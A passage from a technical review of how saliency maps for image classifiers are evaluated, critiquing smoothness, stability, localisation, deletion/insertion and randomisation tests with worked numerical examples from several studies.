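Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and by 25.5 on Imagenette, where smoothing lowered it by another 4.2. The smoothed network misclassified a third of the Imagenette images, compared with fewer than 4% for the ordinary network. Bhusal and colleagues measured the maps only on images that all three networks classified correctly, so the averages leave out the images on which the new networks fail.

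Adversarial training made the maps much more concentrated on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only slightly more on Imagenette. Bhusal and colleagues also added noise to the images and compared the maps by structural similarity. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing increased their stability further. However, adversarial training worsened ROS, and smoothing only partly reversed this. Integrated Gradients showed the same pattern, except possibly on CIFAR-10, where the paper's two tables give different ROS values for the smoothed network. One gives 4.16, which is better than the ordinary network's 4.25, and the other gives 4.36.

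Bhusal and colleagues interpret the worse ROS as a drawback of adversarial training, because the maps change although the output hardly does. The formula may account for part of the worse ROS. It divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, which adversarial training is meant to keep steady. If a map changes by 20% in two networks while the scores change by 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, ROS is twice as high for the second. ROS also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original value. A change from 0.001 to 0.003 therefore counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.3, which penalises sparse maps because they have many values near zero.

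The benefit of smoothing is also uncertain. Bhusal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a filter that takes the plain average of the 3 by 3 block. Their Gaussian filter was so wide that its nine weights differ from those of a plain average by less than 4%. Yet on Fashion-MNIST, the ROS of Integrated Gradients was 8.56 with the Gaussian filter, 10.18 with the plain average and 9.19 with no smoothing. The scores for the two nearly identical filters differ more from each other than from the score with no smoothing. The most likely explanation is chance variation between training runs, but they do not report its size. On CIFAR-10, placing the Gaussian filter deeper in the network made the ROS of plain gradients slightly worse than with no smoothing.

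The ROAD scores stayed about the same or rose for plain gradients. For Integrated Gradients, smoothing left the score unchanged on CIFAR-10 and lowered it slightly on the other two datasets, from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.38 on Imagenette. ROAD scores are hard to compare across networks, because a network that reacts strongly to any missing pixels scores higher whatever the ranking. Scores for random rankings on each network would have helped to separate this sensitivity from the quality of the ranking.

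### What readers thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed the plain gradient maps to 65 master's and doctoral students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each participant saw maps for 10 images from Fashion-MNIST and 10 from CIFAR-10, with three maps per image, one from each version of the network. The 60 maps appeared in random order, and participants did not know which network each came from. They rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that the map gave them enough information to understand the network's decision (sufficiency), and the other was that, having seen the map, they trusted the network's classification (trust).

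At the end, the participants saw the three maps for the same image side by side, chose the one they found easiest to understand and briefly explained why. The table shows each version's average rating and standard deviation, and the share of participants who chose it.

| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 ± 0.75 | 2.02 ± 0.82 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 ± 0.93 | 3.08 ± 0.90 | 27% |
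| With smoothing | 3.33 ± 1.03 | 3.14 ± 1.01 | 58% |

All the differences in ratings were statistically significant. Participants often called the ordinary network's maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharper but incomplete. They praised the smoothed ones for being clear and matching the object better.

This is direct evidence on readability, which most work on smoothness takes for granted. But most of the improvement came with adversarial training, which made the maps more concentrated, and Bhusal and colleagues did not measure roughness. The best evidence for an effect of smoothing is the rise in sufficiency from 2.99 to 3.33, since the Gini index hardly changed between those two networks. Trust rose by only 0.06. The ratings also record whether people felt they understood the decision. Asking them to predict how the network would classify an altered image could test whether they did.

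The ratings cannot establish faithfulness, because the participants had no way to check a map against the network. If the researchers had presented the smoothed network's maps as explanations of the ordinary network, the participants would have had no reason to rate the same pictures differently, even though the maps would have described the wrong model. Praise for a map that matches the object doesn't establish faithfulness either. Fong and Vedaldi's map highlighted the spoon rather than the jar of chocolate sauce, yet it correctly showed what the network used.

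Higher trust in a network also does not mean that the network deserves it. On both datasets in the study, participants trusted the smoothed network most and the ordinary network least, but the smoothed network makes about twice as many errors on unaltered images. It is far more reliable under attack, but participants were judging individual maps, not resistance to attacks.

### Better models and regularised models

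In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) trained networks to have readable gradients and tested whether this made them harder to attack. One term added to the training objective pushed each gradient toward the direction of a target map, and another kept the gradient small. The targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with the weak values set to zero.

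As a control, they scrambled the pixels of the targets. They also trained networks with no target, only a penalty on the size of the gradients. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 20% of its range on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by up to 4 grey levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST | MNIST under attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
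| Ordinary | 99.5% | 9.3% | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Scrambled targets | 97.3% | 54.4% | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Size penalty only | 98.1% | 60.6% | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Intact targets | 98.2% | 66.9% | 85.7% | 46.6% |

Scrambled targets, which contain no recognisable shapes, raised robustness by 45 points on MNIST and 28 on CIFAR-10, compared with 58 and 46 for intact targets. Noack and colleagues attribute the gains from scrambled targets to smaller gradients. Much of the robustness therefore came from regularisation unrelated to the readability of the maps.

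The remaining difference suggests that the pattern of the gradients matters as well as their size. The networks with only a size penalty had smaller gradients than those with intact targets but were easier to attack. Noack and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients contribute to robustness. Another possibility is that the intact targets pass on information about which pixels the adversarially trained network relies on, whether or not people can interpret the maps. Noack and colleagues counter that smoother targets mostly worked better than plain gradients from the same network, and that the new network did better than the one that supplied its targets under the strongest attacks on MNIST.

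A smoother map is evidence of a better model only if the model also improves on something measured without the map, such as accuracy on new images or resistance to the kinds of disturbance it will meet in use. A control like the scrambled targets can then show whether the improvement is related to the maps. Without such an improvement, the smoother map shows only that the regulariser worked. An extreme penalty on gradients, for example, produces a network that gives the same output for every image, so its map is blank and therefore perfectly smooth.

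The softplus networks have smoother maps but no demonstrated advantage as classifiers. The adversarially trained networks are better where attacks are a real danger and worse on ordinary photographs. If a new network is good enough for its task, its owner can deploy it. Its plain gradients will then describe the decisions people face, though they can't explain those the old network already made.

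## How a map can score well without being faithful

A uniform map has the best possible smoothness score although it contains no information, and any map can approach that score by becoming more like it. Take a map $A$ with mean $\mu$ and mix it with a uniform grey of the same average brightness:

$$A' = (1-\lambda)A + \lambda\mu$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the map (0, 1, 1, 8) becomes (2.25, 2.35, 2.35, 3.05). Every difference between pixels shrinks to a tenth of its size, so total variation falls tenfold, pixel variance falls a hundredfold and LINV rises by 2. The pixels keep their order, so the deletion and insertion scores don't change.

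Dividing the map by ten would have the same effect on all three measures, but a correction for scale would cancel it. The same correction works less well against the grey, because the grey adds to the map's length. In the example, LINV still rises by 1.6 if one divides the noise variance by the map's average squared value. Relative input stability improves about sixfold, provided that small changes to the image don't alter the map's total. Dividing the noise variance by the pixel variance cancels the effect of the grey, since pixel variance doesn't depend on the mean. The grey also shows up in the Gini index, which falls from 0.60 to 0.06.

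Blurring a finished map is a riskier way to improve its score, because it can change the ranking of the pixels. Suppose a model multiplies ten pixels by the weights (0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0) and adds up the results, so that the weights are the correct gradient map. Averaging each value with its two neighbours gives (0, 2, 2, 2, 1.33, 2.67, 4, 2.67, 1.33, 0) and reduces total variation from 20 to 9.3. But the third pixel drops from first place to a tie for fourth. If every pixel of the image has the value 1, the area under the deletion curve, as a share of the original output, rises from 0.18 to 0.25 (taking ties from left to right). A deletion test can therefore detect the blur, but not the grey.

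### Turning up the temperature

Raising ERIG's temperature $\tau$ has nearly the same effect as mixing in grey. When $\tau$ is large compared with the squared gradients, $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$ is close to $1 + g_i^2/\tau$, and the share of pixel $i$ at each step becomes

$$w_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1+\frac{g_i^2-\overline{g^2}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of input values and $\overline{g^2}$ is the average squared gradient. The first term is a uniform grey. The second contains everything that distinguishes one pixel from another, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$. Each tenfold increase in temperature therefore adds about 2 to LINV, until the differences become too small for the computer to store.

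In the sweep by Myana and colleagues, faithfulness and localisation peaked at a temperature near 3, but LINV was still rising at 1,000, the highest temperature tested. Had they used LINV alone, they would have chosen 1,000, and 10,000 would have scored even better. The approximation also implies that the ranking of the pixels eventually stops changing, so raising the temperature further improves LINV without affecting deletion or insertion.

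They chose 3, however, and there is a sound reason to even out the shares somewhat. As the input goes from a black picture to the full image, the network's output is flat at first, then rises quickly, then levels off. Myana and colleagues followed the shares over 200 steps for each of 100 images. Of the methods they compared, only ERIG kept the shares close to uniform on the flat stretches and concentrated them where the output rose. This can suppress gradient spikes that contribute little to the prediction. LINV rises in the same way whether the temperature removes such spikes or only adds grey.

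### Choosing settings by their score

Researchers can get a misleading score without cheating. They routinely try several settings and keep the one with the best score, and if the measure is flawed, they may pick the setting that benefits most from the flaw. Even if twelve settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average.

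ERIG's baseline shows the effect that selecting by LINV could have. Myana and colleagues tried twelve baselines on the transformer EVA-02, and the table gives the results for four. "AIC" is a variant of the insertion test that starts from a blurred picture and tracks accuracy against the amount of image information restored. "Overlap" is how much the map overlaps with the object's outline. Lower scores are better only for deletion.

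| Baseline | LINV-C | Insertion | Deletion | AIC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.1 | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.891 | 0.132 |
| Uniform noise | 22.4 | 0.618 | 0.549 | 0.902 | 0.091 |
| Gaussian noise | 23.9 | 0.612 | 0.558 | 0.904 | 0.032 |
| Shuffled windows | 24.6 | 0.549 | 0.659 | 0.913 | 0.027 |

The baseline with the highest LINV-C, which shuffles windows of the image, has the worst insertion, deletion and overlap scores of all twelve baselines. It also has the best AIC, but its maps are hard to recommend because their overlap with the object has fallen by four fifths.

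The gain in LINV may be an effect of scale, since ERIG's values add up to the rise in the network's output from baseline to image. Shuffling windows preserves texture and small details, so EVA-02 may still recognise the object in the shuffled picture. If its output were only 0.01 lower than for the original image, the map would be a hundred times smaller than with a black baseline that gave a rise of 1. That alone would add 4 to LINV-C. This is a guess, but it would also help explain why relative input stability worsened so much, since that measure divides by the length of the map.

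On ResNet101, choosing the baseline the same way would do little harm. The baseline with the highest LINV-C is another scrambled version of the image, and it raises LINV-C from 16.8 to 19.6. Insertion falls from 0.489 to 0.445, but deletion and overlap hardly change.

The ERIG variant whose temperature falls along the path gave more mixed results on ResNet101. The temperature starts at $10^{10}$, which makes the shares uniform, and ends at $10^{-10}$, which gives almost everything to the single input value with the steepest gradient. LINV-C, the noise measure, improved from 16.8 to 19.8, insertion from 0.489 to 0.535, and AIC slightly. But deletion worsened from 0.327 to 0.673 and overlap fell from 0.162 to 0.042, so reporting only noise and insertion could make the variant look like an advance.

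LINV would have given the right warning on the other five networks, where it fell by roughly 9 to 11 points and deletion worsened. The exception on ResNet101 may come from averaging logarithms. If half of the maps had a LINV of 10 and half were almost constant, with a LINV of 30, the average would be 20, but the average noise variance would correspond to a LINV of only 10.3. Such a mixture would explain how the variant could look cleaner on average yet be hundreds of times less stable.

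Myana and colleagues did not game the measure, since they kept the constant temperature and the black baseline, published the unfavourable results, and advise using LINV only alongside faithfulness and localisation. But they set ERIG's temperature after a sweep, while they ran SmoothGrad with its prescribed noise level and number of copies. Tuning would normally give ERIG some advantage on any measure that guided the choice of temperature.

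Researchers can also build a method around the test used to judge it. Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, claim that maps from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients look plausible but are irrelevant to the network's score. They multiply the image by the map, pixel by pixel, and check whether the network still recognises the class. Their method, RelEx, does far better on images altered by an attack. But RelEx searches for a map that keeps the class score high on noisy copies of the image after this same multiplication. This doesn't guarantee success on attacked images, but it gives RelEx an advantage on the test.

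A map with the value 1 at every pixel would also pass, because it leaves the image unchanged. Lim and colleagues rule this out by adding two penalties to the search. The first penalises the sum of the map's values, and the second applies when the network can still predict the class from the part of the image the map leaves out.

### SmoothGrad against Integrated Gradients

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are established methods, and neither was designed with LINV in mind. The table compares them on the six networks that Myana and colleagues tested. Each cell lists Integrated Gradients first and SmoothGrad second.

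| Network | LINV-C | Overlap | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 6.6 / 10.1 | 0.078 / 0.129 | 0.395 / 0.183 | 0.388 / 0.514 |
| EfficientNet | 6.9 / 8.7 | 0.064 / 0.101 | 0.359 / 0.252 | 0.477 / 0.544 |
| MobileNetV4 | 6.0 / 7.8 | 0.083 / 0.136 | 0.169 / 0.077 | 0.467 / 0.560 |
| ViT-Base | 7.2 / 9.3 | 0.054 / 0.115 | 0.535 / 0.367 | 0.649 / 0.798 |
| EVA-02 | 7.6 / 9.6 | 0.053 / 0.104 | 0.561 / 0.385 | 0.726 / 0.828 |
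| DeiT3 | 7.2 / 9.6 | 0.021 / 0.030 | 0.644 / 0.429 | 0.679 / 0.778 |

On every network, SmoothGrad has less estimated noise and overlaps the object better, but its insertion and deletion scores are worse, and its insertion scores are the lowest of all six methods. A viewer who judged the maps by how clean they look and how well they overlap the object would prefer SmoothGrad each time.

The tests may underrate SmoothGrad. Take the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ and an image with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.1$. The gradient is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad gives (1, 2) and ranks the second pixel first. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives (1, 0.2) and ranks the first pixel first. Setting the first pixel to black lowers the output by 1, and setting the second to black lowers it by 0.2, so Integrated Gradients scores better on the deletion test. But SmoothGrad correctly shows that the output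 is twice as sensitive to the second pixel. Removing a pixel is a large change, close to the one that Integrated Gradients measures, while SmoothGrad measures how a blurred version of the model responds to small changes in the input.

SmoothGrad did better when Myana and colleagues removed whole bird parts instead of pixels. They used FunnyBirds, computer-generated pictures of birds assembled from labelled parts such as beaks and wings. One of its tests adds up the map's values over each part, removes the parts one at a time, and computes the rank correlation between the sums and the drops in the class score. SmoothGrad had the highest average correlation of the six methods on a vision transformer (0.56) and on VGG16 (0.42), compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for Integrated Gradients. But on ResNet-50, SmoothGrad had 0.09 and Integrated Gradients had 0.18.

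Adding up the values over a part hides errors within it, so SmoothGrad may rank parts well even if it ranks pixels badly. Another FunnyBirds test keeps only the parts that the map marks as important and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The prediction stayed the same for 82 to 84% of the images with SmoothGrad and for 86 to 94% with Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad's faithfulness therefore depends on the size of the regions and how the test uses them, and one could not predict either result from its lower noise.

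### Winning at localisation with a grey map

The overlap score, an average over 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, can reward a map that contains no information about the object. For example, a map could be 0.5 everywhere except for one black pixel and one white pixel. Nearly the entire image then counts as highlighted at thresholds below 0.5, so the overlap equals the object's share of the image, while at thresholds above 0.5 the overlap is practically zero.

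The published figures allow a rough estimate of that share. On ResNet101, IDGI's maps are almost empty after thresholding, yet they classify 63.2% of the pixels correctly as object or background, so the background must cover about 63% of the average image and the object about 37%. The grey map would then have an average overlap of 0.17 to 0.20, depending on how the software treats the threshold at exactly 0.5, which is higher than the 0.162 of ERIG, the best of the six methods.

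The grey map does worse than ERIG on pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that the thresholded map classifies correctly. It would score about 0.50, while ERIG scores 0.658. Myana and colleagues consider pixel accuracy less informative than overlap, and it has the opposite weakness, since an entirely black map would score about 0.63. Reporting both measures makes either problem visible. SmoothGrad has better overlap and pixel accuracy than Integrated Gradients on five of the six networks. The additional pixels it highlights on those five must lie on the object more often than not, so its better overlap does not come only from highlighting a larger area.

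The two measures give conflicting results for a signed variant of ERIG, which multiplies each pixel's share by the sign of its gradient. If the sign keeps changing along the path, the contributions cancel. Myana and colleagues suggest that this mostly removes background, where the direction of a pixel's influence is less consistent. On ResNet101, overlap rises from 0.162 to 0.251, but pixel accuracy falls from 0.658 to 0.524, so the maps also highlight much more of the background. The signed maps are noisier, with LINV-C dropping from 16.8 to 11.0. Insertion worsens from 0.489 to 0.311 and deletion from 0.327 to 0.700. Here the noisier map has the better overlap, whereas with SmoothGrad the smoother one did. In both cases, the map with the better overlap is less faithful by deletion and insertion.

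Another common measure of localisation, the pointing game, checks only whether the brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the boxes cover 59% of the average image, so a random pixel would succeed equally often. Grad-CAM had a perfect score on the transformer Swin-B, but only 51% of the total importance in its maps fell inside the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map.

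### Can deletion and insertion settle the matter?

Much of the case against clean but unfaithful maps depends on deletion and insertion tests, which are open to Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that a score may fall only because the altered image is unfamiliar. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a network that shows how this happens. They set its weights by hand so that each class's score is the number of pixels of a particular colour. Every pixel of a relevant colour therefore counts equally, and the correct map is known exactly.

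The researchers chose the network's weights themselves because training would not guarantee that the network used every object that determined the right answer. In one of their experiments, a trained network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the relevant objects in the centre.

To imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar images, Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour the network was not designed to handle, and connected them at random to the rest of the network. Suppose the score for red is 100 and a deletion test paints over a red pixel with an unfamiliar colour. The score should fall to 99, but if the extra channels happen to add 3, it rises to 102, and the test counts a correct map as wrong. They conclude that the usual tests based on altered images are unreliable.

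Their alternative compares the map directly with the known answer, but it is also biased towards methods that smooth within patches, because the correct maps consist of evenly coloured patches. The same smoothing would erase the answer for the checkerboard model.

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2019, called ROAR (remove and retrain). ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information about the class.

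But retraining tests a different network. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct map gives the first pixel all the importance. If we remove that pixel and retrain, the new network learns to use the second, and accuracy stays the same. The correct map then scores no better than one that highlights an irrelevant pixel. Retraining is therefore better for finding which pixels are informative than for checking which ones a given network relied on.

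Myana and colleagues raise a different objection, that deletion, insertion and AIC depend only on the order of the pixels. The maps (8, 1, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 2, 1) have the same order, but the first shows one pixel dominating, while the second shows importance widely shared. If only one of these maps is right, the tests cannot show which.

This is a fair criticism of the tests, but lower noise still isn't evidence of faithfulness. Such evidence would have to come from a test in which the sizes of the values matter. The FunnyBirds tests qualify because they add up the values over parts of the bird. ERIG's average lead on these tests was 3.4% on completeness, which combines several checks of whether the map covers the parts that matter and avoids the rest, and 2.1% on whether the map changes correctly with the class. By comparison, its LINV lead over the next-best method on ImageNet corresponds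 to a noise variance millions of times lower. Adding up values within a part averages out much of the noise, which may hide some of the benefit, but there is no sign of a gain in faithfulness close in scale to the gain in LINV.

### Scrambling the network

Randomisation tests avoid altered images by altering the network. A map that explains a trained network should change if one replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It works as follows:

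1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Randomise the last layer and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input, computing a new map each time.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by structural similarity (SSIM).

If a method's maps remain similar after the network's weights are scrambled, the method seems to depend little on what the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation did badly on this test. The test can also detect this problem in some very smooth and stable maps. Attention Rollout, for example, multiplies the attention weights of a transformer's layers and does not use the class score, so its map stays the same when only the final classification layer is scrambled or a different class is chosen. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it was the most stable of 13 methods on the transformer ViT-B/16, with a maximum sensitivity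 of 0.090. Its brightest pixel lay inside the object's box 64% of the time, barely more often than a random pixel.

Binder and colleagues noticed that randomisation tests and tests on altered images can rank methods in opposite ways. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients under randomisation. But they did clearly better when the researchers replaced the most important patches of the image with blurred copies and tracked the network's output. Randomisation produces an unnatural network and blurring produces an unnatural image, so neither test's result is enough to dismiss the other's.

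Part of the disagreement comes from noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in the two maps, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5 and $C$ is negligible. The factor is 0.5. Adding independent noise with a variance of 3 to both maps leaves the expected covariance at 0.5 and raises both variances to 4, so the factor falls to about 0.125. The noisier maps look more sensitive to the network's weights, although the only difference is noise.

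Unlike smoothness scores, which favour blank maps, this test favours rough ones. Binder and colleagues prove that, if the average brightness of the patches is fixed and the covariance is not negative, maps with zero covariance minimise the expected similarity. Random maps generated without using the network would therefore pass with an almost perfect score. Plain gradients have an unfair advantage for the same reason, because they resemble noise in ReLU networks.

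The order of scrambling causes a second problem. If one scrambles only the later layers, the network has the form $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact early layers and $g$ is the scrambled later ones. A pixel that doesn't affect $\phi(x)$ can't affect the output, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must assign that pixel zero importance both before and after scrambling, so some similarity between the two maps is correct.

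Binder and colleagues kept the layers of VGG-16 up to the twelfth and scrambled the rest. Both before and after, the LRP maps showed structure along the outline of a fish and on a golf ball and flagstick, while a lake and the grass remained unimportant. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry information past the scrambled weights, and the class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones after they scrambled a single layer.

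Guided Backpropagation's maps may stay similar partly for legitimate reasons, but that doesn't make them faithful. In the experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, people looking at the maps identified the right object less than half the time.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and scrambles the network from the input upwards so that intact early layers can't shape the result. The similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly, as one would expect if noise had been lowering them, while those of Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest difference between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either averaging leaves a lot of noise behind, or most of the difference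 has another cause.

The second repair does without similarity. Hedström and colleagues sort a map's values into bins and compute the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram. They then scramble the whole network, make a new map $\hat{e}$ and calculate how much the entropy has risen from that of the original map $e$:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e})-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Hedström and colleagues reason that scrambling a network makes its output less certain, so a faithful map should become less informative and its entropy should rise. A generator of random maps no longer passes, because its entropy is about the same before and after scrambling. A map that ignores the network scores exactly zero. They tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. None reached the entropy of a random map after scrambling, and none was best on all four combinations.

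The formula gives higher scores to maps that start with low entropy, since a rise from 2 to 3 counts as 50% but a rise from 4 to 5 counts as 25%. Histogram entropy also doesn't depend on where the values are in the image, so it doesn't measure visual disorder. A map that brightens evenly from left to right is smooth, but it has the highest possible entropy because it fills every bin equally. Normally distributed noise has lower entropy because most of its values fall into the middle bins. A method whose maps turned into smooth ramps when the network was scrambled would therefore score higher on this test than one whose maps turned into noise.
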